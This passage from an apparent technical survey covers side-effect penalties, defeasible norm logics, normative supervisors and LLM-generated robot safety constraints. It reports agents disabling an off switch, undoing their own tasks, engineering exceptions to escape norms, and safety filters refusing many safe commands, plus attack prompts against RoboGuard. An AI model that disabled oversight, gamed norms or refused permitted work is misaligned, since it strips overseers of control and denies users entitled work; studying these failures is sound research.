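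In their tests, an agent using relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline left the sushi alone. It also avoided pushing a box into a corner, which the measure based on returning to the baseline state failed to prevent. But the researchers chose β in each test using a hidden score of what the designer wanted, and an author who has left things out of a specification has no such score. The versions that penalize only losses also led the agent to disable an off switch when used with the do-nothing baseline.

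Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash as soon as its driving program did nothing, the program would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

An LTL formula describes only one run, so it can't by itself compare that run with a baseline. An author could get around this by adding propositions for a simulated copy of the house in which the robot does nothing. The clause `G (window_open ↔ window_open_sim)` then requires the window to be open exactly when it would have been open if the robot had done nothing.

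This works only if the same chance events occur in both copies. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%, so the simulation has to match what the person actually does. According to the paper, it is unclear how to do this outside a simulated environment.

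### Keeping future tasks possible

The same paper argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks the vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. The method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for still being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a goal state picked at random.

By itself, this reward would also lead the agent to take the sushi, because a future task might involve it. The method adds an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task. If the real agent would need n steps and the reference agent n′, the extra reward is

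$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$$

where γ is a discount factor below 1. The slower of the two determines the reward, so the real agent loses by being worse placed than the reference agent but gains nothing by being better placed. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, no task that requires the sushi can earn anything. In environments without chance, the incentives are the same as with relative reachability, and the paper proves that doing nothing then earns the highest possible extra reward.

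In gridworld tests, the exact version of the method caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. An older approach, which rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state, protected a vase in these tests but failed whenever the task itself required an irreversible action. After that action, the agent had no reward left to lose, so it pushed boxes into corners to save time.

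The exact version ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the researchers did not need to know the designer's true preferences to choose β. They used the largest value that still let the agent complete its task or, with the approximation, earn at least 90% of the task reward.

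### When the agent undoes its own task

A do-nothing baseline creates a new problem called offsetting, in which the agent completes its task and then reverses the result. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt and rewarded the agent for taking it off before it fell. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the penalties, agents learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back.

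The parcel formula allows the same behavior, since `F delivered` stays true even if the robot carries the parcel back to the front door afterwards. If the robot is penalized for every fact that differs from the do-nothing run, including the parcel's position, it can reduce the penalty by returning the parcel.

One remedy is to compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. One step after the agent rescues the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, so putting it back on the belt no longer reduces the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found no offsetting with this stepwise baseline. However, the baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. To detect delayed damage, the method simulates what would happen if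 the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action.

Even then, the stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from undoing something it should undo. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If the baseline assumed the agent had never left the house, the agent would have a reason to close the door.

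The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, while saving the vase is the task itself. The paper recommends combining the do-nothing baseline with a task reward that depends on the state, which the agent keeps earning as long as the vase is safe. For the parcel, the specification's author can replace `F delivered` with `F G delivered`, which requires the parcel to stay delivered.

### Counting other people's interests

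Relative reachability and the future-task reward measure what the agent itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf without limiting its own options, but shorter agents can then no longer reach the object.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead bases the extra reward on other agents. When the acting agent finishes, it receives the total reward that others can expect from then on, averaged over the goals they might have and multiplied by a "caring coefficient". An agent that counts the sushi customer's interests would have a reason to leave the dish alone, because taking it would make the customer worse off.

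In one experiment, two agents share a workshop with a single key, and each has to use the key to make a box. The second agent follows a fixed policy.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's behavior | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

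Returning the key adds 1 to the first agent's cost and cuts the second agent's by 90, so the first agent starts returning it when the coefficient exceeds 1/90. A small coefficient prevents most of the harm, and raising it above 1 only shifts the cost of waiting from one agent to the other.

A high coefficient can also make the agent interfere. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner hates people walking through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the acting agent crosses the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it walks around. With a coefficient of 10 it builds a fence, which incurs a penalty of 50 and forces a third agent to take the longer path as well.

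Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes harm to others without rewarding help, by comparing each agent's prospects at the end with their prospects at the start. In one example, several agents take turns playing with a doll. An agent using the basic version moves the doll closer to most of the others, while an agent using this version leaves it in place because moving it would harm one of them. But comparing with the start brings back the earlier problem that the agent also loses reward when someone else's actions or the weather make another agent worse off.

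All these versions require an estimate of what other agents want and how well they can expect to do, and the paper doesn't address how to get a realistic one. Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. For the parcel errand, the author would have to decide how many points of satisfaction probability to trade for sparing the resident ten minutes behind a locked door.

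## Supplying unstated norms with defeasible and default rules

A home robot that delivers parcels will probably also fetch laundry and water plants, and most limits on the parcel errand apply to those errands too. If an author writes 15 of these limits as clauses in each of 20 task formulas, there are 300 clauses to write and keep consistent. The author can instead write the 15 norms once, in a separate norm base, and let a program work out which apply in each situation. The parcel formula can then be as short as `F delivered`.

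General norms have exceptions. A robot should not lock doors, for example, but it should during a break-in. The norm base therefore needs a logic in which one norm can override another.

### Rules with exceptions

Raymond Reiter, who also devised successor state axioms, published default logic in 1980. It adds rules of the following form to classical logic:

$$\frac{\text{door}(d) : \text{keep\_unlocked}(d)}{\text{keep\_unlocked}(d)}$$

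Under one default rule, the reasoner may conclude that the robot must keep a door unlocked if this contradicts nothing else the reasoner accepts. If a second default leads to the opposite conclusion during a break-in, whichever default the reasoner applies first blocks the other. There are then two acceptable sets of conclusions, and basic default logic has no way to prefer one.

Defeasible deontic logic adds priorities and a way to express obligations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes its parts, which the table illustrates with the parcel house. O(p) means p is obligatory, so O(¬p) means p is forbidden.

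| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | `break_in` | There is a break-in now |
| Strict rule | `strike_vase → damage_property` | Holds without exception |
| Defeasible rule | `⇒ O(¬lock_door)` | Holds unless something overrides it |
| Defeater | `resident_agrees ⇝ O(lock_door)` | Blocks the ban on locking but creates no duty to lock |
| Priority | `r2 > r1` | Rule r2 overrides rule r1 when they conflict |

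A defeater can express strong permission, the kind that an authority has deliberately granted.

The logic also distinguishes regulative norms, which state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, from constitutive norms, which state what counts as what. In Neufeld's traffic example, drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. A program can recognize the permission as an exception to the ban only if it has the constitutive norm that turning right counts as proceeding. It needs another such norm to interpret "safe", perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

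In the parcel house, "striking the vase counts as damaging property" is a constitutive norm. Together with a general ban on damaging property, it forbids the robot from striking the vase, even if whoever wrote the parcel task never thought about vases.

### Deriving a norm about locked doors

The two norms about doors and the priority between them are:

- r1: `⇒ O(¬lock_door)`
- r2: `break_in ⇒ O(lock_door)`
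- `r2 > r1`

On an ordinary evening, `break_in` is not among the facts, so r2 does not apply. Rule r1 has no conditions and nothing opposes it, so the program concludes that locking the door is forbidden.

During a break-in, the program can derive the opposite:

1. It looks for a rule that supports `O(lock_door)` and finds r2, whose condition is now a fact.
2. It checks that no fact or strict rule settles the matter the other way.
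3. It looks for rules that support `O(¬lock_door)` and finds r1.
4. It checks whether a stronger rule overrides r1, and r2 does.
5. It concludes that locking the door is obligatory.

If the author forgets the priority, neither rule overrides the other and the program derives neither conclusion. The robot may then lock the door or leave it open. This is still better than standard deontic logic, a formal system for obligations. As Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, two contradictory obligations in that system make everything obligatory.

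If the author writes the priority backwards, as `r1 > r2`, the robot must leave the door unlocked during a break-in. Both norms are correct, but `r1` overrides `r2`, the norm that should apply in a break-in.

An author could express this example in LTL by adding the exception to the clause about doors, but would have to edit the clause again for each new exception, and exceptions can have their own exceptions. Neufeld argues that LTL works well for straightforward safety constraints but is less suited to legal and ethical norms, because people can make mistakes when they translate the interactions between rules and exceptions by hand. Defeasible deontic logic keeps each exception in a separate rule, though this doesn't solve the qualification problem. A program can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

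### What to do once a norm is broken

People often have norms for what to do after breaking another norm. Someone who breaks a vase should sweep up the glass. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963.

A plain LTL clause provides no such guidance. Suppose the specification is `F delivered ∧ G vase_intact` and the robot knocks over the vase by accident. `G vase_intact` is now false whatever happens next, so every policy from that point on has a satisfaction probability of 0. Sweeping up the glass, leaving it on the floor and abandoning the parcel are all equally good under the formula.

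Adding a clause about the glass doesn't help:

`G vase_intact ∧ G (¬vase_intact → F glass_swept)`

Any run in which the vase stays whole automatically satisfies the second clause, so the two clauses together are logically equivalent to the first alone. Without the first clause, the robot has a reason to sweep up, but it may drive through the vase whenever it has time to sweep afterwards.

Hatschka and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in a puzzle about holiday cottages. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception to the ban, so a seaside fence breaks no norm. The white-paint rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so a white fence inland is better than a brown one but still worse than none. If white paint were treated as an exception, a white fence inland would no longer violate the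 ban.

Their solution uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds sets of conclusions that fit a list of rules. They write each norm as a weak constraint, which a solution may violate for a penalty. For an inland cottage, having no fence violates none of the norms, a white fence violates one and a brown fence violates two. The solver minimizes the total penalty, so if there is already a fence, the result is that it should be white. The programmer has to add the seaside exception to the rule about paint as well, or the program would require seaside fences to be white.

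Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver minimizes violations at the highest level first, and weights matter only within a level. In another of their examples, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to the hospital. The duty to the child is on a higher level, so the solver chooses the hospital. If several small duties together should outweigh one large duty, the author can put them on the same level and adjust the weights. Ranked clauses in planning use the same idea.

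### Checking a learner's actions against norms

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori connected defeasible deontic logic to a learning agent in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). The agent learns its task without any norms. When it acts, a separate program called a normative supervisor does the following at each step:

1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts.
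2. The supervisor combines these facts with the norm base and with strict rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover derives which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the one it values most among the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor allows only those that break the norms least.

Under the rules in the second step, an obligation to take one action forbids all the others. Rule r2 above would therefore need the extra condition that the door is unlocked. Without that condition, the robot could do nothing but lock the door until the break-in ended.

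The researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man. The player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for extra points after eating a special pellet. The norm base forbids eating ghosts. In a later test by Neufeld with two ghosts and 1,000 games, an agent without a supervisor averaged 1.67 ghosts eaten per game, and one with a supervisor averaged 0.04. Both won about 91% of their games. Some of the remaining violations were probably unavoidable, because Pac-Man can get trapped between two ghosts.

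The supervisor checks only the current step, so its guidance can be poor. Neufeld compares this to telling a driver that a road is private only when the car reaches it. The driver has to turn back, but would have chosen another route if told earlier.

To help agents plan ahead, Neufeld used the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever the theorem prover can show that its action was forbidden. It learns separate estimates of future game points and future penalties. To choose an action, it either adds the two estimates, with a weight on the penalties, or finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the most expected points among them.

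The first test used a small grid with one ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. Both ways of combining the estimates gave the same results.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor during play only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties during training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

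Training with penalties left about a sixth of the violations, while the supervisor alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play. Combining the two worked best on almost every measure.

Neufeld also proved that the policies with the fewest violations are the same whatever the size of the penalty, so a designer doesn't have to work out how many points a ghost is worth. However, if the agent adds up points and penalties, someone still has to find a large enough weight. Giving avoiding violations strict priority over scoring points removes this need, but in the larger maze, where the agent had to estimate values from a few features, it led Pac-Man to stay at his starting position, where he couldn't break any norms.

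These agents don't handle every contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose the parcel robot must wait for the resident to pass and, if it doesn't wait, must sound a warning. At each step it can take only one action, which is to wait, warn or drive on silently. The duty to wait therefore strictly forbids the other two actions, and both receive the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to prefer warning to driving on silently. Broken glass on the floor is easier to handle because it is a fact about the current state and can trigger an ordinary rule about sweeping.

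Hatschka and colleagues replaced the supervisor's theorem prover with their answer set program and compared the two over 1,000 games each. With a ban on eating any ghost, ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.043 to 0.031, and average running time from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. With a ban on eating only the blue ghost, violations fell from 0.01 to 0.001 per game, but the share of games won also fell, from 94.0% to 90.6%. They think this is probably because their Pac-Man will lose a game rather than eat a ghost.

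To encode the ban on eating ghosts, Hatschka and colleagues had to determine which moves, from which positions, could lead to eating a ghost, and then forbid those moves. They acknowledge that this becomes cumbersome for duties that indirect effects can violate. For example, a robot that must keep a child dry has to avoid splashing the child, and may also need to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

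### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019), De Giacomo, Iocchi, Favorito and Patrizi proposed a different way to attach norms to a learning agent. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do. Their bolt contains formulas in temporal logics for finite runs, each with a reward the agent receives for satisfying it. The agent learns from its own observations and reward, the bolt's rewards, and the state of the automaton that tracks the formulas.

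The agent and the bolt can have different sensors. In one of the paper's examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the bolt requires it to give each guest one of each but no alcohol to minors. The robot's task description covers where people and drinks are, while the bolt uses propositions about the guests' identities and ages. This could help with omissions caused by a task's limited vocabulary. A household bolt could include `food_frozen` even if the delivery program had no such proposition. The automaton also tracks which guests have had a drink, so the robot's state description doesn't have to.

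Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the technique to social, legal and ethical norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). Designers had to find suitable weights for these normative bolts by trial and error, and had to retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), by the same researchers, treats each norm as a separate objective so that an algorithm can choose the weights and follow a ranking of the norms.

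### The Pinocchio pipeline and deliberate exceptions

The systems described so far assume a single agreed norm base. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) allows for several parties who disagree about exceptions. In its pipeline, models of these parties assess a learning agent's behavior, much as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio on right and wrong.

Alcaraz's main example is an autonomous taxi subject to the norm that vehicles must not stop on the road, with one model for the taxi company and one for law enforcement. The company's model includes the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which counts against applying the norm, but this exception requires the taxi to be in service. The law enforcement model removes the exception if a parking space is nearby.

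A program collects the arguments that apply in the current state and accepts those that nothing attacks. It then rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps. If the taxi is in service but close to a parking space, the parking argument defeats the taxi argument, and the ban on stopping applies again. The agent receives a penalty if it has stopped. Like Neufeld's agents, it learns separate estimates of reward and violations, and it prioritizes avoiding violations.

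After two million learning steps in a simulated town of 10 × 10 squares, the taxi scored 77 of the 79 points possible without violations. In a second version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The taxi scored the maximum of 140.5 and broke no norms, but it waited until evening to collect its passenger. The rules treated a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and late taxis were allowed to speed.

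Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, where an agent brings about an exception so that it no longer has to comply. People do it when they adopt a dog during a lockdown because dog owners may go outside. The home robot could do it with rule r2. If opening a window sets off the burglar alarm and the labelling function treats the alarm as a break-in, the robot can open a window and then lock the resident out of the hallway without breaking either norm about doors.

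To discourage this, Alcaraz has the agent also learn which of its actions make exceptions more likely. The simplest method ranks actions first by violations, then by how often they disregard norms that the agent itself has suspended, and finally by reward. More elaborate versions also consider whether the agent could reach its goal while following every norm, and whether it had a legitimate reason for triggering the exception. A tram may have a legitimate reason for being late, such as waiting for passengers at a busy stop, but it should still make up the time without speeding if it can.

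Alcaraz compared the methods on six test cases. An agent that maximized only its reward behaved as desired in one of them. The simplest method succeeded in four, and the most elaborate in all six. The cases are tiny environments without chance events, and Alcaraz designed them to represent the situations in his own definition. He also notes that no method can yet guarantee that norm avoidance won't occur.

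### What a norm base still leaves out

A norm base only partly solves the problem of omitted constraints, because it forbids only the side effects its norms cover. In the parcel errand, suppose the task formula is `F delivered ∧ G ¬hit_person`, and the norm base forbids locking doors and damaging property, where striking the vase counts as damage. The norm base then forbids strategies that break the vase or lock the resident out, though the task's author mentioned neither. But nobody wrote a norm about the freezer, so the planner unplugs it, since this still gives a higher satisfaction probability than the careful strategy.

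Broad norms don't fully solve this, because their effect depends on constitutive norms, which state what counts as what. The ban on damaging property could cover thawed food, but only if someone adds that thawing food counts as damage and the program can connect the thawing to the unplugged freezer. In Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments, the norm base banned eating the blue ghost indirectly, by stating that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. When the larger maze introduced an orange ghost, Neufeld had to add a constitutive norm for it, because the duty of benevolence would not otherwise have protected that ghost.

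A single extra line can also remove protection. After Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the trained agent in the small maze went from eating 0.142 ghosts per game back to 0.851, the same as an agent with no norms. This was correct, since the permission was meant to override the ban. But a household norm base could contain such a permission by mistake. If the robot may push aside objects that block its way, and striking the vase counts as pushing it aside, the permission could cancel the vase's protection.

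Learning norms from data could fill some of the gaps. Alcaraz's pipeline includes an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of past decisions. The algorithm averaged 91.5% accuracy on six standard datasets, but these covered subjects such as medical diagnosis and types of wine rather than norms. It requires the norm itself to be known beforehand. Other methods try to extract norms from observed behavior, but Alcaraz objects that one of them can't distinguish a norm from a convenience. If everyone takes the lift to the tenth floor, the method could classify taking the lift as obligatory.

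Defenders can reply that a norm base doesn't need to be complete to be worthwhile, because people can review it once and reuse it for many tasks. Suppose a norm matters for 20 tasks and anyone writing a specification has a 10% chance of forgetting it. With a separate author for each task, two formulas lack the norm on average, and there is an 88% chance that at least one lacks it. With a single author for the whole base, the average is also two, but either every task has the norm or none does. Writing norms in one place therefore doesn't reduce the average number of omissions by itself. The benefit comes from careful review, which is practical for one base but perhaps not for 20 formulas, and from being able to protect all 20 tasks with one correction after an accident. But a wrong priority also affects all 20.

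How easy a correction is depends on the system. The normative supervisor can apply a new norm immediately because the agent it supervises learned without norms. Alcaraz's agent needs more training before it can follow a new norm. Retraining may not be enough. When Neufeld added the permission to eat the blue ghost in the larger maze, the norm-guided agent at first still learned to avoid both ghosts because its features didn't distinguish their colors. It learned to use the permission only after Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each ghost.

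## Using language models to propose missing constraints

A norm base protects the freezer only if somebody thinks to include a norm that covers it. Large language models are trained on a lot of writing about households, so one might well mention thawed food if asked what could go wrong when a robot recharges in a kitchen. Several research groups have built systems in which a language model suggests safety constraints that the user did not state.

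### The procedure

The person writing the specification gives the model the task, a description of the scene and the list of propositions, and asks which constraints a reasonable person would take for granted. The model lists them in English and then writes each one as a formula. A program checks that the formula is grammatical and uses only known propositions, that it doesn't contradict the other clauses, and that some controller could still satisfy the whole specification. Finally, a person accepts or rejects each clause.

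Suppose the person who wrote the parcel formula does this on a dark evening and the model proposes four constraints. These are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Proposal in English | Formula | Automatic checks | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase | `G vase_intact` | Pass | Accept |
| Keep the freezer running | `F freezer_plugged` | Pass | Correct the formula |
| Don't bother anyone with bright lights | `G ¬lights_on` | Fail, because the robot can't steer in the dark | Reject |
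| Don't wake the baby | None | Fail, because no proposition covers noise | Set aside until there is one |

The freezer formula is grammatical but useless. F only requires the freezer to be plugged in at some point, and it is plugged in at the start, so every run satisfies the formula. The model should have written `G freezer_plugged`. A person who reads only the English would accept the clause, so it helps to also show them a run that the formula allows, such as one in which the robot unplugs the freezer at the second step.

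With that correction, the author adds two clauses, which rule out two of the robot's four strategies. The planner now chooses a strategy that locks the resident out of the hallway and satisfies the specification with probability 0.98. The model proposed no clause about the door, so there was none for the checks to test or the person to reject.

### Translating an instruction and adding to it

Many systems use language models only to translate what the user said. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, a system that turns an English instruction into explicit task constraints and a map of the things the instruction mentions, and lets the user inspect this interpretation. Given "take the parcel to the study and don't hit anyone", a perfect translator would return the original parcel formula. The user could confirm that the formula captured the whole instruction, but the robot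 could still break the vase because the instruction doesn't mention it.

A system that proposes missing constraints has to go beyond the instruction, and it usually also has to translate its proposals from English into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues found that language models write grammatical LTL over 90% of the time, but the formulas often don't mean what the person intended. Their clearest figures are for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the PDDL problems GPT-4o generated were valid, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference answer. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

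These percentages shouldn't be applied to single LTL clauses. A PDDL problem lists objects and a starting state as well as a goal, which gives a translator more chances to make mistakes, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low, but they know of no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Asking the user about ambiguous wording or splitting a long requirement into parts reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. The remaining errors can create false assurance, because a program that checks a plan against the wrong formula can report no violation.

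### Where the proposals come from

Systems narrow the broad question "What could go wrong?" in different ways. RoboGuard starts from general rules. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The robot maintains a map of the places it can go, the objects it has seen and the places from which it can reach them. A language model receives the rules, the map and the list of robot actions, but not the user's instructions. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes an LTL formula for each.

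The propositions in these formulas are actions applied to things on the map, such as `goto(region_1)`. A program translates the planner's proposed plan into these propositions and runs it through the automaton for the combined formula. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the robot follows the safety formula.

The language model thus does part of what constitutive norms do. The designer writes "don't harm anyone", and the model determines which places and objects this rule concerns. The clauses also change with the map. In a test with a physical robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints. When the robot saw someone, RoboGuard added a clause that stopped the robot from driving into them.

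None of the three rules would protect the vase. A designer could add "don't damage property", but if the only relevant action is `goto(hallway)`, the only way to protect the vase is to ban going to the hallway.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's final plan always satisfies the generated formula, and note that safety therefore depends on whether the formula matches the designer's idea of safety. They tested this with prompts meant to make the planner produce seven kinds of harmful behavior, such as blocking an emergency exit. The success rate of the most effective prompts fell from 92.3% without RoboGuard to 2.3% with it, and no safe tasks were blocked. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas, often because a requirement involved timing or a subtle meaning, such as a hammer's possible use as a weapon. In a simulated office building, removing the model's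 step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and also making its output more random raised it to 25.7%.

In *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes preconditions and postconditions for each of the robot's actions. It also writes invariants for the whole task, which are conditions that must hold at every step. In one example, a robot can pick up an object only if it is at the object's location, isn't already holding it and has the skill to pick things up. The invariants require that no object disappears or is duplicated and that immovable objects stay where they are. The rule about immovable objects is a form of hard inertia, but neither invariant covers breakage. Another language model writes the robot's code using these conditions as a guide, and SafePlan then checks the code against them.

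Obi and colleagues tested this part of SafePlan on 18 simulated tasks that had caused errors in earlier systems. The average success rate rose from 22% to between 84% and 95%, depending on the model. The tasks involved objects that weren't in the scene, skills the robot didn't have, and ambiguous names. Blocking faulty code counted as a success. The result shows that written conditions help a robot avoid impossible actions, but it doesn't show that the model identifies side effects.

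LogicGuard learns from what the robot has already done. In this system, which Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, introduced, one language model chooses actions and another, the critic, reads the completed runs. The critic proposes rules of the form

$$G(\varphi_s \rightarrow X\,\varphi_a),$$

where φₛ describes a situation and φₐ requires or forbids an action. In the video game Minecraft, for instance, a player who already has a wooden pickaxe must not make another. The critic looks for actions that produced error messages, wasted effort, and situations in which the existing rules left the agent with nothing to do.

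On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. Its critic worked only on tasks that had failed, so part of the gain may come from retrying them. In Minecraft, adding the critic raised an agent's success at finding a diamond from four of five attempts to every attempt and reduced the average number of actions from 45.5 to 35.8.

Most of these rules are about efficiency, and the method would be difficult to adapt to side effects because breaking a vase doesn't produce an error message. The critic also proposes rules only for situations that occurred in a past run, and the system deletes any rule that the agent tries to violate too often. This is a reasonable way to remove bad efficiency rules, but `G vase_intact` would be among the first rules deleted because it blocks the parcel planner's preferred route on every errand.

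SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), starts with a search for hazards. A language model examines the command by itself, then the scene, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 combinations. Consequential hazards, the closest of the four to side effects, include dangerous results of actions that looked safe, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The model must also flag missing information about the person rather than assume that everything is fine.

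A second stage matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote, drawing on a safety standard for personal care robots. The templates contain formal conditions with blanks for the objects involved. Fixed rules then determine the outcome. SafeGate rejects the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It asks the user if crucial information is missing or if a hazard has no template. Otherwise it accepts the command and combines the templates into a task safety contract, which has three parts:

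- Invariants must hold at every step. For the parcel errand, one could be that the vase is whole.
- Guards must hold before a particular action, for example that nobody is in the hallway when the robot sets off.
- Abort conditions halt the robot immediately, for example if a child runs in front of it.

A program checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor keeps checking during the errand. People wrote the templates, so the model doesn't have to compose temporal formulas, but it can still choose the wrong template or fill in the blanks incorrectly. If the model mentions a hazard that has no template in SafeGate's library, the robot asks about it, but SafeGate accepts the command when the model never mentions the hazard.

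### What the benchmarks measured

The largest tests of SafePlan and SafeGate were about whether a robot should accept a command at all. SafePlan has a screening stage that forbids a command if it finds a legal, organizational or personal objection, and otherwise permits it. Obi and colleagues ran this stage with three models on 621 commands, 127 of them safe. With an ordinary prompt, the models accepted every safe command but also 61% to 86% of the unsafe ones. With SafePlan, they accepted only 6% to 8% of the unsafe commands, but also only 57% to 71% of the safe ones.

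The later SafeGate benchmark has 230 commands, including some ambiguous ones for which the right response is to ask for more information. The table also includes SELP, a planner that derives temporal-logic constraints from the wording of a command.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
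| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate has the best balance between safe and unsafe commands. Its rate of zero on the 100 unsafe commands is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% on commands of the same kind. It did poorly on ambiguous commands, where GPT-4o with a plain prompt asked for clarification more than three times as often. The results on ambiguous commands may matter most for finding out what the user left unsaid. An example of such a command is a request to take a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, when the robot doesn't know what the bottle contains.

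Obi and colleagues also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator. In some, the command left out crucial information. In others, harmless things became dangerous in combination, or the robot finished its task but left a hazard behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, whereas RoboGuard let 28 through. SELP accepted all ten scenarios with missing information because nothing in the wording of the commands was objectionable. However, every scenario was hazardous, so a robot that refused all commands would have scored the same as SafeGate.

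The more serious limitation for omitted constraints is that these tests score only whether the robot accepts or refuses a command. The robot should accept "Take the parcel to the study" and then leave the vase, the door and the freezer alone. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot and describe them as useful, but do not report how many of the necessary constraints the contracts contained.

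AM-Bench, the 2026 benchmark of computer tasks described earlier, comes closer because it scores agents on constraints that some of its instructions omit. However, it measures the damage from omissions rather than a model's ability to fill them in. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts omitted constraints among the safety risks for robots that handle objects and reports a shortage of safety benchmarks for them.

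The robot studies used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. A current model might miss fewer hazards and refuse fewer safe commands, but these results can't show by how much.

### How the proposals go wrong

A model can miss a constraint because it doesn't make the necessary connection, as with the hammer, or because its input doesn't include the object. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation of RoboGuard. If the robot's camera hasn't picked up the vase, the map doesn't include it, and nothing in the model's input would prompt a constraint about it.

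The opposite error is to invent a constraint that blocks the task. A model instructed to respect privacy might label the study a private room and forbid the robot to enter it. A realizability check catches this clause, because no controller can then deliver the parcel. It doesn't catch a clause that only forces the robot to take a slow route. Even a low error rate matters when the model proposes many clauses. If each of 20 clauses has an independent 5% chance of ruling out the errand, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Reviewing the clauses individually is therefore better than accepting or rejecting the whole list.

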